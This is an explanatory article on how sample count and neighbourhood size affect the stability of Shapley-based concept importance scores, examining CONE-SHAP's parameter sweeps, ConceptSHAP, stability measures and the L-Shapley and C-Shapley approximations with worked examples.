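# How Sample Count and Neighbourhood Size Affect the Stability of Concept Importance Scores

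## Concept scores and why they are estimated by sampling

Concept importance scores measure how strongly a human-readable part of an input, such as "wheel" or "stripes", affects the output of an AI model. They are a type of attribution, an explanation that divides a single prediction among the parts of the input that produced it. Calculating exact scores usually takes too many runs of the model to be practical, so most methods estimate them from a random sample of cases. Two estimates for the same model and input can therefore give different scores, and sometimes a different order of importance.

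How much the runs differ depends on settings the analyst chooses, such as the number of samples and the size of the neighbourhood. The neighbourhood is the set of other parts that may interact with the part under study. A larger sample reduces random noise, but changing the neighbourhood can change the quantity that the method is estimating.

### From pixels to concepts

Many attribution methods score raw units (the pixels of an image, or the words and pieces of words, called tokens, that a language model reads). A map of pixel weights shows which regions matter, but the viewer has to work out what they mean. *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* (Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar, 2022) reviews methods that score concepts instead, and describes an experiment on whether concept scores help people understand a model. Been Kim and co-workers trained image classifiers on photographs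 with captions, so that one classifier relied on the pictured object and another on the caption. They asked 50 people to identify which classifier relied on which. Only 52% answered correctly using pixel maps, about the rate expected from guessing. People almost always answered correctly when given scores from TCAV, which measures how sensitive a class score is to a concept. The test suited concept scores well because "object" and "caption" were the only two candidates.

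Li, Kuang and colleagues (2021) introduced the CONE-SHAP method in *Instance-wise or Class-wise?*. They cut each image into segments, which are patches treated as single units, and grouped the segments that the model represents similarly. Each group became a concept. For the class "jeep", the important concepts included bodies, windows, plates and wheels. The front window had the highest score in one photograph, at 0.49, but the body scored highest in another photograph where the front window was not visible.

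For text, the *ConceptX* method from *Concept-Level Explainability for Auditing & Steering LLM Responses* (2025) similarly scores the concepts in a prompt instead of every token.

### Coalitions and the Shapley value

The simplest way to score the wheels would be to hide them and measure how far the model's jeep score falls. This method fails when concepts can substitute for each other. If either the wheels or the body is enough for the model to recognise a jeep, hiding only one of them doesn't lower the jeep score, so both get an importance score of zero.

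The remedy is to test each concept alongside different sets of other concepts. A coalition is a subset of the units that stays in the input while the rest are absent. A value function, written v, assigns a number to every coalition, usually the model's output when only those units are present. The marginal contribution of a unit is the change in a coalition's value when that unit joins it. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022) compares this to a company whose daily profit depends on which employees come to work. An employee's marginal contribution to a group is the extra profit the company makes when that employee works alongside the group.

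A model still needs a complete input when a unit is absent, so something has to replace that unit. *MorphoSHAP* (2026), which scores shapes in images, uses mid-grey. Other methods use values from real examples. Chen and colleagues separate this choice from the choice of estimation method. The separation matters for stability because a different filler gives a different value function, and therefore different exact scores, before any sampling begins.

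The Shapley value combines the marginal contributions into one score. The game theorist Lloyd Shapley introduced it in 1953 as a way to share the proceeds of a joint effort. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, described it as a player's "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random". For unit i in a set N of n units, the formula is:

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big]$$

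Here S runs over every coalition without unit i, and |S| is the number of units in it. The term in brackets is the marginal contribution, and the fraction in front is its weight. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) explain this weight as the probability that exactly the members of S arrive before i if the units arrive one at a time in random order. Every coalition size therefore has the same total weight, 1/n.

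Three concepts are few enough to work through by hand. Suppose a classifier gives an image of a jeep these (invented) scores:

| Concepts present | Jeep score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.00 |
| Wheels | 0.20 |
| Windows | 0.10 |
| Body | 0.30 |
| Wheels, windows | 0.40 |
| Wheels, body | 0.60 |
| Windows, body | 0.50 |
| Wheels, windows, body | 0.90 |

The wheels add 0.20 on their own, 0.30 when they join the windows, 0.30 when they join the body and 0.40 when they join both. With n = 3 the weights are 1/3 for the empty coalition, 1/6 for each coalition of one and 1/3 for the coalition of two:

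$$\phi_{\text{wheels}}=\tfrac13(0.20)+\tfrac16(0.30)+\tfrac16(0.30)+\tfrac13(0.40)=0.30$$

The same sum gives 0.20 for the windows and 0.40 for the body. The three scores add up to 0.90, the full value of the image. This property, called efficiency, holds for every Shapley value when the empty coalition is worth zero. It does not hold when concepts are hidden one at a time. The drops are then 0.40, 0.30 and 0.50, which add up to 1.20 because this method counts joint effects more than once. Shapley proved that his formula is the only one that satisfies efficiency and three other conditions: interchangeable units get equal scores, a unit that never changes the value gets zero, and the scores for a sum of two games are the sums of the scores for each game.

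### ConceptSHAP

Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-Aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, made early use of the Shapley value for concepts. Their score, ConceptSHAP, describes a model's behaviour over a whole dataset. Each concept is a direction in the model's internal activations, the numbers that one of its layers produces. The value of a coalition S of concepts is its completeness:

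$$\eta(S)=\frac{\text{accuracy using only the concepts in }S-\text{chance accuracy}}{\text{accuracy of the original model}-\text{chance accuracy}}$$

To measure the accuracy in the numerator, the researchers train a small network to rebuild the layer's activations from the concept readings alone, then pass these through the rest of the model. A completeness of 1 means the concepts support predictions as accurate as the original model's, and 0 means no better than guessing. If a model is right 90% of the time on a two-way choice, and 86% of the time using the concepts alone, completeness is (0.86 − 0.50)/(0.90 − 0.50) = 0.90. A concept's ConceptSHAP score is calculated with the Shapley formula above, using η in place of v.

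An extreme case in the paper shows the effect of this averaging. A model answers "yes" when an odd number of m concepts are present, and each concept is present independently with probability one half. If any one concept is left out, "yes" and "no" are equally likely, so every coalition short of the full set has completeness 0. Scoring a concept alone would give it 0, and scoring it by removal from the full set would give it 1, whereas ConceptSHAP gives each concept 1/m.

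On a collection of film reviews, Yeh and colleagues found four concepts with a joint completeness of 0.97 and ConceptSHAP scores of 0.280, 0.306, 0.174 and 0.141. By efficiency, exact scores would add up to 0.97. The published scores add up to 0.901, so either they are approximate or they use a slightly different measurement of completeness. In an image experiment with 50 animal classes and 53 concepts, the researchers estimated the scores with KernelSHAP, a regression method that uses a subset of the coalitions.

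### The cost of exact scores

Concept scores are estimated because there are often too many coalitions for exact calculation. Each concept is either present or absent, so n concepts form 2ⁿ coalitions. Ten concepts form 1,024 coalitions, 20 form 1,048,576, and the 53 animal concepts form about 9 × 10¹⁵. Li and colleagues note that an image can contain more than a hundred segments. Even 100 segments form about 1.3 × 10³⁰ coalitions, which would take about 40 million billion years to evaluate at a million per second. Sarpong and Commey put the practical limit for exact calculation at about 20 features.

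One coalition may also need many model evaluations, and researchers count an explanation's budget in these evaluations. In *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, Patel (2026) filled in absent features with values from 40 real records and averaged the results. With 1,500 sampled coalitions, each explanation took 60,000 evaluations, even though the model had only 12 features.

An analyst can estimate Shapley values with less computation by sampling random orderings of the concepts. For each ordering, the analyst adds the concepts to the input one by one and records how much the value rises at each step. A concept's average rise over many orderings approaches its Shapley value. *Climate-model factor separation with Shapley values and efficient sampling* (2026) traces the technique to Mann and Shapley in 1960 and recommends using each ordering for all the units at once, which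 keeps the estimated scores adding up to the correct total. *RelShap* (2026) describes an alternative in which the analyst picks a coalition size at random, with every size equally likely, and then picks a random coalition of that size. Picking the size first is essential because drawing all coalitions with equal probability would favour middling sizes and estimate the Banzhaf value instead.

### Sampling error and approximation error

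An estimator's target quantity is the value it approaches as the number of samples grows, with every other setting fixed. Sampling error is the variation between repeated runs caused by random sampling, and averaging over more samples reduces it. Approximation error is the gap between the target quantity and the score the analyst wanted, so it remains however many samples are averaged.

In the jeep example, the wheels contribute 0.20, 0.30 or 0.40 in a single random ordering, each with probability one third. The mean is the correct score of 0.30, and the standard deviation is 0.082. Averaging over R independent orderings divides the standard deviation by √R, so halving the sampling error takes four times as many orderings.

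Suppose the analyst saves effort by restricting the neighbourhood so that the wheels can interact with the body but the windows stay hidden throughout. The wheels then contribute 0.20 if they are added before the body and 0.30 if they are added after it. The average is 0.25, which is 0.05 below the score the analyst wanted to estimate.

| Orderings averaged | Spread and typical error, all concepts | Spread, wheels and body only | Typical error, wheels and body only |
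|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.082 | 0.050 | 0.071 |
| 4 | 0.041 | 0.025 | 0.056 |
| 100 | 0.008 | 0.005 | 0.050 |
| 10,000 | 0.0008 | 0.0005 | 0.050 |

"Spread" is the standard deviation between runs, and "typical error" is the root-mean-square distance from 0.30. The restricted version is more stable in every row. With a single ordering, it is also more accurate, because its lower noise outweighs its fixed gap. With four or more orderings, it is less accurate, and beyond 100, further sampling barely improves its accuracy.

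Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, found a case where stable scores missed the intended target. SHAP, the Shapley-based method that Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, often fills in absent features from a set of background examples. Condensing that set into a few cluster centres greatly reduced the differences between runs, but it also changed the value function. For a decision tree on consumer-credit data, the researchers compared the top three features with those from an explanation that used the full training set. Disagreement exceeded a threshold taken from randomly perturbed rankings in 89% of comparisons with the condensed background, and in 6% with plain random samples of 100 examples.

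A fixed random seed can also give a false impression of accuracy. The seed is the number that starts a computer's random-number generator, and the same seed reproduces the same random orderings. If only one ordering is sampled and the seed produces body, windows, wheels, the wheels will score 0.40 on every run, which is 0.10 too high. For LIME, which fits a simple model to sampled variations of an input, *Explainability Fact Sheets* (2019) recommends a fixed seed or deterministic sampling to make explanations consistent. This consistency is useful for checking someone else's work, but it hides the sampling error.

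Patel fixed the seeds so that each explanation was reproducible, then repeated the explanations with other seeds to measure the noise. The experiment had six variants, each replacing exact ages with a few age bands before the data reached an income classifier. For LIME, the change in the score for age exceeded the noise between seeds in only two variants. A study with one seed could have mistaken the changes in the other four for real effects.

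### Measures of stability

Stability is how closely repeated runs on the same model and input agree, either in the scores or in their ranking. For example, two runs might each use one ordering of the jeep's concepts. Run A draws the order windows, wheels, body and gives the body 0.50, the wheels 0.30 and the windows 0.10. Run B draws the order body, windows, wheels and gives the wheels 0.40, the body 0.30 and the windows 0.20.

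| Measure | Definition | Runs A and B |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation across runs | The spread of one concept's score over repeated runs | 0.07 for the wheels |
| Spearman correlation | The correlation between the concepts' ranks in two runs: 1 for the same order, −1 for the reverse | 0.50 |
| Kendall correlation | The share of concept pairs in the same order in both runs, minus the share in opposite order | 0.33 |
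| Jaccard overlap of top-k sets | The number of concepts in both top-k sets, divided by the number in at least one | 0 for k = 1; 1 for k = 2 |

The Jaccard overlap ignores order within the top set, so it reaches 1 at k = 2 even though the top-ranked concept has changed. *Explainability of Complex AI Models with Correlation Impact Ratio* (2026) reports an overlap of 1.00 among the top eight features and a Kendall correlation of 0.98 on synthetic vehicle data, so the same eight features appeared in slightly different orders.

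Whether an explanation looks stable can depend on the measure used. In one of the credit-data tests by Hwang and colleagues, which used a neural network as the model, the distance between the score vectors of two runs almost never exceeded its random reference level, but the disagreement between their top-three sets did so in 49% of comparisons.

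## CONE-SHAP's test of draws and neighbours

CONE-SHAP estimates how much an image segment matters by hiding it along with a few randomly chosen neighbours. It draws M sets of k neighbours for each segment. In 2021 Li and colleagues varied M and k in turn and chose M = 1 and k = 5. Their results suggest that one draw is enough to rank concepts for a whole class. Performance was still improving at k = 5, so five neighbours may not be enough. They did not report how much the scores vary between runs.

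### Finding the concepts

CONE-SHAP takes its method of grouping similar segments into concepts from ACE, which Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues introduced in *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (2019). ACE needs no human labels. The researchers used 50 training images per class and cut each image three times, into 15, 50 and 80 segments, so that concepts could range from textures to whole objects. They sorted the segments into 25 clusters, kept the 40 segments nearest the centre of each cluster, and dropped clusters that were small or came from only a few images.

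As a check, 30 people looked at sets of six images and picked the one that did not belong. They chose correctly 99% of the time for ACE's concepts and 97% of the time for concepts that people had labelled. But ACE sometimes splits what a person would call one concept into several. In one case it identified wavy, calm and shiny ocean surfaces as three separate concepts with similarly high scores.

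Li and colleagues kept ACE's three resolutions, which give 145 segments per image, but used 20 clusters because they judged that an object rarely has more than 20 meaningful concepts. They enlarged each segment to the original image's size and clustered the segments by their activations in one of the model's pooling layers. The main change from ACE was in the scoring. ACE uses TCAV, which gives a concept one score for the whole class, whereas CONE-SHAP scores every segment in every image and then combines the results.

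### Scoring a segment

A segment's neighbours include the segments that touch it (physical neighbours) and segments in the same image that belong to the same concept (semantic neighbours). The front wheel of a jeep might have the bumper and the road as physical neighbours and the rear wheel as a semantic neighbour. Li and colleagues assume that other segments hardly affect the wheel's contribution.

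The method measures changes in the logit, the raw score the model gives a class before converting its scores to probabilities. The value of a coalition is the fall in the logit when its segments are hidden. The wheel's marginal contribution is therefore the extra fall from hiding it when some of its neighbours are already hidden. Segments outside the drawn set stay visible.

In an invented example, k = 1 and the draw picks the bumper. The jeep logit is 9.0 for the full image, 7.5 without the wheel, 8.0 without the bumper and 5.5 without either. Hiding the wheel lowers the logit by 1.5 when the bumper is visible and by 2.5 when the bumper is hidden, so the wheel scores 2.0. If the draw had picked the road, and the road did not interact with the wheel, the wheel would have scored 1.5. A larger M reduces this sampling error by averaging over more draws.

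The general estimate, which is Equation 14 in the paper, can take this form:

$$\hat\phi_i=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{t=1}^{M}\;\sum_{S\subseteq N_t}\frac{|S|!\,(k-|S|)!}{(k+1)!}\,\big[g(x\setminus S)-g(x\setminus(S\cup\{i\}))\big]$$

Here N_t is the set of k neighbours in draw t, g is the logit, and x∖S is the image with the segments in S hidden. The inner sum is the exact Shapley value of segment i in a game whose k + 1 players are the segment and its drawn neighbours. The outer sum averages this value over the M draws. The quantity that the average approaches depends on how the method handles k, and Li and colleagues prove two theorems about it.

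CONE-SHAP scores a concept for a class by averaging the estimates for all of the concept's segments. It scores a concept for a single image by adding up the estimates for the concept's segments in that image.

Averaging over a class removes much of the noise from a single draw. If a class has 50 images, as in ACE, it has 7,250 segments, or about 360 per concept. Suppose the random choice of neighbours gives each segment's score a standard deviation of 0.5 logits. The average over 360 segments then has a standard deviation of about 0.03, compared with about 0.19 for the roughly seven segments per concept in a single image. M = 1 can therefore be adequate for a class but too noisy for a single image.

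### The cost of draws and neighbours

Each draw takes 2^(k+1) model evaluations, because the model is run on every subset of the k neighbours, with and without the scored segment. M draws therefore take M × 2^(k+1). Li and colleagues give the number of evaluations as order M × 2^k, which differs only by a constant factor. At M = 1 and k = 5, a segment needs 64 evaluations and an image with 145 segments needs 9,280. By comparison, an exact calculation for one segment with 12 neighbours would take 8,192.

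Adding a neighbour doubles the number of evaluations per segment, whereas adding a draw at k = 5 adds 64. Two draws of five neighbours therefore require as many evaluations as one draw of six.

The paper is ambiguous about whether k includes the scored segment. Its text describes sampling k neighbours, but the sums in its equation count the segment as one of the k. If k does include the segment, all these amounts of computation would be half as large, and k = 1 would mean hiding the segment without any neighbours.

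### SSC and SDC

Li and colleagues judged the settings with two tests that Ghorbani and colleagues had adapted from earlier work on pixels. SSC stands for "smallest sufficient concepts" and SDC for "smallest destroying concepts". The names refer to the smallest set of concepts that lets the model recognise the class, or whose removal makes it fail. In practice, both papers report the model's accuracy after a given number of concepts has been added or removed:

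- SSC starts without the image's concepts and adds them in order of importance. If the ranking is good, accuracy rises quickly.
- SDC starts with the full image and removes concepts in order of importance. If the ranking is good, accuracy falls quickly.

Researchers can also run each test from the bottom of the ranking. Adding or removing the least important concepts should make little difference.

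Ghorbani and colleagues ran both tests on 1,000 validation images from 100 classes of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Removing the top five concepts made the model misclassify more than 80% of the images it had previously classified correctly.

### The two sweeps

To test the settings, Li and colleagues picked five ImageNet classes at random. They first held k at 5 and increased M from 1 to 3. The table shows accuracy in per cent, with the calculated amount of computation in the last row.

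| Test | Better if | M = 1 | M = 2 | M = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSC, most important | Higher | 43.2 | 44.0 | 42.0 |
| SSC, least important | Lower | 6.4 | 6.8 | 5.2 |
| SDC, most important | Lower | 33.2 | 34.0 | 33.2 |
| SDC, least important | Higher | 82.8 | 85.2 | 86.0 |
| Evaluations per segment | | 64 | 128 | 192 |

They then held M at 1 and increased k from 1 to 5:

| Test | Better if | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | k = 4 | k = 5 |
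|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSC, most important | Higher | 31.6 | 34.0 | 38.8 | 40.8 | 42.8 |
| SSC, least important | Lower | 11.2 | 8.8 | 8.0 | 8.0 | 5.6 |
| SDC, most important | Lower | 41.2 | 40.4 | 36.8 | 36.4 | 32.4 |
| SDC, least important | Higher | 83.2 | 83.8 | 82.4 | 84.0 | 84.8 |
| Evaluations per segment | | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 |

Li and colleagues wanted to balance the amount of computation against performance. They concluded that M = 1 was "enough to approximate the Shapley Value" and that five neighbours were sufficient for "relatively high performance". They used both settings in the rest of their experiments.

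The claim about M goes further than the test supports. SSC and SDC measure how well a ranking predicts changes in accuracy. Neither compares the estimates with exact Shapley values, so a score could do well on both and still be far from the Shapley value.

### How much of the difference is noise?

The setting M = 1, k = 5 appears in both sweeps, which gives a rough check on the noise. The two sets of results differ by 0.4 points for SSC-most (the test that adds the most important concepts), 0.8 for SSC-least, 0.8 for SDC-most and 2.0 for SDC-least, an average of 1.0 point. Across the four tests, the 12 possible comparisons between two values of M have an average gap of 1.3 points, and ten of the 12 gaps are no larger than 2.0.

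Changing M therefore made little more difference than repeating the same setting. The paper does not make clear whether both sweeps used the same five classes, so the choice of classes may have contributed to the gaps between repeats. Only SDC-least showed a steady trend in the M sweep, improving by 3.2 points from M = 1 to M = 3. SSC-most was 1.2 points worse at M = 3 than at M = 1.

The paper does not state the size of the test sample, but the results suggest 250 images. Of the 32 accuracies in the two tables, 31 are multiples of 0.4, and in a test on 250 images each image changes the accuracy by 0.4 percentage points. Five classes with 50 images each, the number per class in ImageNet's validation set, would give that total. The exception, 83.8, could be a misprint. A test on 500 images could also produce 83.8, but then about half of the results should fall between multiples of 0.4.

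If the sample did have 250 images, an accuracy of p has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/250), which is about 3.1 points for SSC-most, 3.0 for SDC-most, 2.3 for SDC-least and 1.5 for SSC-least. If two settings were tested on separate sets of images, the difference between their SSC-most results would have a standard error of about 4.4 points.

Comparing settings on the same images gives a smaller standard error, because only the images whose outcome changes add noise. Suppose the move from M = 1 to M = 2 corrects 11 images and makes 9 others incorrect. Accuracy then rises by 0.8 points, the same as the SSC-most result, with a standard error of about 1.8 points. The published table does not include the number of images that changed, so the actual standard error could be higher or lower.

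These standard errors cover the choice of images within the five classes, but not the choice of those five from ImageNet's 1,000. The images in a class are also not fully independent tests of a setting, because if a class has one ranking, a change in its top concept affects the test for all of its images.

The small effect of M may be partly due to the small size of the neighbourhoods. Regions on a flat map border fewer than six others on average, so a draw of five may include most of a segment's physical neighbours. When a segment also has few semantic neighbours, repeated draws will overlap heavily and give similar scores. Extra draws could matter more at k = 1, where each draw would depend on a single neighbour, but Li and colleagues varied M only at k = 5.

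### Whether five neighbours are enough

The effect of k is larger. SSC-most rose by 11.2 points from k = 1 to k = 5, or 28 of 250 images. This is about 2.6 standard errors even if the two settings were tested on separate images. SDC-most improved by 8.8 points, or about two standard errors on the same basis.

These improvements continued to the end of the sweep at k = 5. Between k = 4 and k = 5, SSC-most rose by 2.0 points, as much as in the previous step, and SDC-most fell by 4.0 points, its largest fall in the sweep. Individual steps are noisy, so these changes do not prove that k = 6 would have done better, but the results show no plateau to suggest that k = 5 was enough. Of the values tested, k = 5 was the best on three of the four measures, by a clear margin over k = 1, but it also required the most computation.

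The reason for the improvement is also unclear. A larger k includes more of the neighbourhood in each draw, which can reduce sampling error, but it also changes the quantity being estimated. The sweep kept M at 1, so it cannot separate these effects.

A larger experiment in the same paper gives a different impression of how much neighbours matter. Li and colleagues compared CONE-SHAP with other scoring methods on 20 classes, using the image classifier Inception-V3. One of these methods, occlusion, hides one segment at a time and ignores interactions, so it is equivalent to k = 0. Another, Monte Carlo SHAP, samples coalitions without restricting them to neighbours. The researchers also removed each type of neighbour from CONE-SHAP in turn.

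| Method | SSC, top 1 | SSC, top 5 | SDC, top 1 | SDC, top 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACE | 11.63 | 48.57 | 60.97 | 17.88 |
| Occlusion | 44.40 | 61.36 | 34.58 | 8.38 |
| Monte Carlo SHAP | 44.56 | 63.36 | 34.48 | 5.91 |
| CONE-SHAP | 46.56 | 67.78 | 34.15 | 4.73 |
| CONE-SHAP without physical neighbours | 44.02 | 66.00 | 36.56 | 4.92 |
| CONE-SHAP without semantic neighbours | 45.56 | 66.41 | 34.75 | 4.86 |

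With one concept added, occlusion was 2.2 points behind CONE-SHAP. In the five-class sweep, however, k = 1 was 11.2 points behind k = 5. The larger gap is surprising because half of the weight in a k = 1 score is on the drop that occlusion measures. If k includes the scored segment itself, k = 1 is occlusion, and the two results are even harder to reconcile. The choice of classes could explain the discrepancy, in which case the steep improvement with k may not hold for other classes.

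Both types of neighbour seem to help a little. Li and colleagues ran each test with one to five concepts, which gives 20 comparisons between the full method and the two reduced versions. The full method was better in 17, worse in two and tied in one. The largest gap was 3.4 points. The reduced versions change which segments can interact, so the comparisons reflect differences in the quantity being estimated as well as in the noise.

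### Why accuracy can stay flat while scores change

The sweeps probably tested only one concept at a time. At M = 1 and k = 5, SSC-most was about 43% and SDC-most about 33%. These figures are closer to the 20-class experiment's results with one concept (47% and 34%) than with two (56% and 18%). If so, SSC-most and SDC-most in the sweeps depend only on which concept ranks first.

Two invented runs for a jeep show how much such a test can miss:

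| Concept | Run A | Run B |
|---|---|---|
| Front window | 0.49 | 0.38 |
| Body | 0.31 | 0.22 |
| Wheels | 0.24 | 0.30 |
| Road | 0.02 | 0.05 |

The front window's score falls by more than a fifth, and the body and wheels swap ranks. But the front window is still first and the road is still last, so all four test results are identical. The Spearman correlation between the runs, 0.80, would reveal the change in order.

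Accuracy can also stay the same when the top concept changes. If ACE's three ocean surfaces have nearly equal scores, sampling error could put any of them first, and removing one might affect accuracy about as much as removing another. The published figures are averages over five classes, so a gain in one class can cancel a loss in another.

Accuracy is also limited as a measure because it changes only when the model's predicted class changes. Hiding a concept might lower the jeep logit from 9.0 to 6.0, but if the next-highest class has a logit of 5.0, the prediction is still correct. *FaCT* (2025), a later study of concept explanations, tracks the fall in both the logit and accuracy. It also compares importance measures on the same set of concepts, so that differences in the concepts do not affect the result.

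Li and colleagues recognised that SSC and SDC "merely take into account whether concepts are ranked rationally", so they introduced other measures, among them faithfulness. Faithfulness is the correlation between the concept scores and the average fall in the model's output when each concept is removed, adjusted for the concept's number of segments. For the top five concepts, it was 0.954 for CONE-SHAP, 0.933 for Monte Carlo SHAP and 0.925 for occlusion. Faithfulness depends on the size of the scores, but the published sweeps of M and k do not include it, the spread of scores or the rank agreement between runs.

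The evidence for M = 1 is therefore strongest for rankings across a class, where averaging over many segments reduces the noise. Li and colleagues used the same settings to explain single images, which have far fewer segments per concept. The sweeps offer little evidence about how stable those explanations are.

### Doubts about SSC and SDC

Later researchers have questioned whether tests that hide concepts are reliable, because a model trained on ordinary photographs may behave unpredictably when most of an image is missing. *Sparse Subspace Clustering for Concept Discovery (SSCCD)* (2022) and *Multi-dimensional concept discovery (MCD)* (2023) therefore use SDC but avoid SSC, which would need a realistic way to fill in the missing areas. The SSCCD paper adds that SDC results can depend strongly on the filler, although the test's ranking of competing methods usually does not.

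The concern applies especially to SSC in the CONE-SHAP sweeps. At k = 5, CONE-SHAP hides at most six segments at once, so it measures a segment's effect in a mostly complete image, whereas SSC with one concept measures accuracy in a mostly empty image. A concept could be important in one setting and unimportant in the other, even with no sampling error.

Kumar and Ahuja (2026), in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, reject deletion tests because, they argue, there is no clear way to delete one concept without affecting others, and the altered inputs may be unrealistic. Their alternative, SURF, uses the concepts and their importance scores to reconstruct the model's outputs for all classes, then measures the error.

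They also replaced the importance scores of a perfect explanation with random ones, leaving the concepts unchanged. An older reconstruction test still rated the explanation as perfect because it did not use the scores. With SURF, the rank correlation between the real and reconstructed outputs fell from 1.00 to 0.13. SSC and SDC use the order of the scores, so they would not fail in quite the same way, but they too ignore changes in the scores that leave the tested concepts the same.

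### Later use of the method

Nobody appears to have published a repeat of either sweep or adopted M = 1 and k = 5 as defaults in a later study. The results still come only from a 2021 test on five classes. In *Post-hoc Self-explanation of CNNs*, Boubekki and Clemmensen (2026) briefly describe CONE-SHAP as a version of ACE that replaces TCAV with SHAP. They argue that it keeps ACE's limitations: the segmentation does not depend on what the model has learned, and isolated segments are unlike the complex images the model was trained on.

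CorrSHAP, a related method described in *Towards Explainable Image Classification* (Hasić, 2025), also limits which segments can interact. It calculates the correlation between segments and evaluates combinations only of those whose correlation exceeds a threshold. The threshold sets the size of the neighbourhood, much as adjacency and shared concepts do in CONE-SHAP, but CorrSHAP does not draw k neighbours at random.

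Hasić compared three versions of CorrSHAP with Monte Carlo SHAP on four image classifiers, using two segmentation methods for each. The tests added or removed segments in order of importance and summarised the model's response as the area under a curve, on a scale from 0 to 100. The fastest version was usually within 1.5 points of Monte Carlo SHAP, and always within 2, and ran about 18 to 55 times faster.

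On one classifier, the slowest version of CorrSHAP took 10.53 seconds per image and the fastest took 0.73, yet their scores for adding segments were 76.41 and 76.36. Like the CONE-SHAP sweeps, these results compare average performance and do not show whether repeated explanations of the same image agree.

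## L-Shapley and the error that more draws do not remove

Averaging over more draws makes CONE-SHAP's scores more repeatable, but it can leave them well short of the Shapley value. Part of the gap comes from ignoring segments outside the neighbourhood, and part comes from drawing only k neighbours at a time, which excludes coalitions of more than k neighbours from the average. With nine neighbours and k = 5, a score that should be 0.50 can settle at 0.28 however many draws the analyst averages. Changing k can also reverse the order of two concepts even though repeated runs agree perfectly.

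### L-Shapley

CONE-SHAP's formula for a neighbourhood has the same form as L-Shapley's (the L stands for "local"). Chen, Song and colleagues (2018) introduced this earlier method in *L-Shapley and C-Shapley*, with bounds on its error. They were concerned that sampled Shapley values can be very noisy when the sampling budget is small.

The method treats an input as a graph, a set of points joined by links. In a text, each word has a link to the next word. In an image, each pixel has a link to the pixels directly beside, above and below it. The neighbourhood of a word contains the word itself and every word within r links of it. (Chen and colleagues write this radius as k, but CONE-SHAP's k is a number of neighbours.)

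Their example is a film review: "It is not heartwarming or entertaining. It just sucks." The word "not" is neither positive nor negative on its own, so its importance depends on the words near it. With r = 1, its neighbourhood is "is not heartwarming". "Entertaining" is three words away, so the neighbourhood includes it only when r is at least 3.

L-Shapley is the exact Shapley value of a word in a game whose only players are the words in its neighbourhood:

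$$\hat\phi_i^{L}=\frac{1}{|N_r(i)|}\sum_{\substack{T\subseteq N_r(i)\\ i\in T}}\binom{|N_r(i)|-1}{|T|-1}^{-1}\big[v(T)-v(T\setminus\{i\})\big]$$

Here N_r(i) is the neighbourhood of word i, including i itself, and T is a coalition that contains i. In the experiments, v(T) was the log probability that the model assigned to its predicted class when blank padding replaced the words outside T.

L-Shapley involves no random sampling, so repeated runs give identical scores. Any error in them is approximation error.

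Computation rises quickly with the radius r. A neighbourhood in the middle of a text has 2r + 1 words and therefore 2^(2r+1) subsets. Half of these subsets also occur in the previous word's neighbourhood, so each word adds 2^(2r) new evaluations, or 4 at r = 1, 64 at r = 3 and 1,024 at r = 5.

### C-Shapley

C-Shapley saves computation by using only connected coalitions, which in a text are unbroken runs of words. Only (r + 1)² runs in a word's neighbourhood contain that word, which is 16 at r = 3 and 36 at r = 5. At r = 2, L-Shapley also tests "not" in the coalition "It not heartwarming", which C-Shapley omits. Such a phrase rarely occurs in real text, so the model's response to it may mean little. Chen and colleagues argue that "not heartwarming" would give a similar marginal contribution.

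The formula adds up the marginal contributions over every run U that contains the word:

$$\hat\phi_i^{C}=\sum_{U\in C_r(i)}\frac{2}{(|U|+2)(|U|+1)|U|}\big[v(U)-v(U\setminus\{i\})\big]$$

C_r(i) is the set of these runs. The weights come from the Myerson value, a version of the Shapley value for players who can cooperate only through links in a graph. It suits a model in which the effects of separate runs add up.

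The printed weights have a flaw at small radii. When r = 1, every coalition that contains the middle word is an unbroken run, so L-Shapley and C-Shapley use the same four coalitions and should agree. Their weights differ:

| Words present with "not" | L-Shapley weight | C-Shapley weight |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| "is" | 1/6 | 1/12 |
| "heartwarming" | 1/6 | 1/12 |
| "is" and "heartwarming" | 1/3 | 1/30 |
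| Total | 1 | 8/15 |

A word that adds 0.30 to every coalition would score 0.30 with L-Shapley but only 0.16 with C-Shapley. The derivation assumes that every run has an absent word on each side, but a run that reaches the edge of the neighbourhood has none on at least one side. For radius r, the weights sum to 1 − 2/(r + 2) + 1/(2r + 3), which is 0.79 at r = 5 and approaches 1 as r grows. The flaw did not affect the experiments, because Chen and colleagues used a regression version of C-Shapley that does not need these weights.

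### The error bounds

L-Shapley is accurate if distant words give little extra information about the scored word. Chen and colleagues bound this extra information by a small number, ε. Their condition requires a set S of words inside the neighbourhood, including the scored word. Whichever of the other words in S a reader already knows, learning any words outside S must add at most ε of information about the scored word. This must hold both with and without knowledge of the class label.

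The label matters because it can connect features that are otherwise unrelated. Suppose two features are independent coin flips and the label records whether they match. Anyone who knows the label and one flip can work out the other. If the two features are far apart, a method that ignores distant features would miss this interaction.

Under this condition, the expected gap between a word's L-Shapley score and its Shapley value is at most 4ε. If S is the whole neighbourhood, the proof gives a bound of 2ε. For a smaller S, the proof compares the Shapley value with the score based on S, then that score with the L-Shapley score. Each comparison contributes at most 2ε.

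The bound for C-Shapley is 6ε, which is 2ε more than the bound for L-Shapley. It also requires that, for every run inside S that contains the scored word, words that do not touch the run give at most ε of information about the scored word beyond what the rest of the run gives. However, the bound fails with the printed weights. If a word is independent of all the others, whether or not we condition on the label, ε and the bound are both 0, yet at r = 1 C-Shapley gives the word only 8/15 of its Shapley value.

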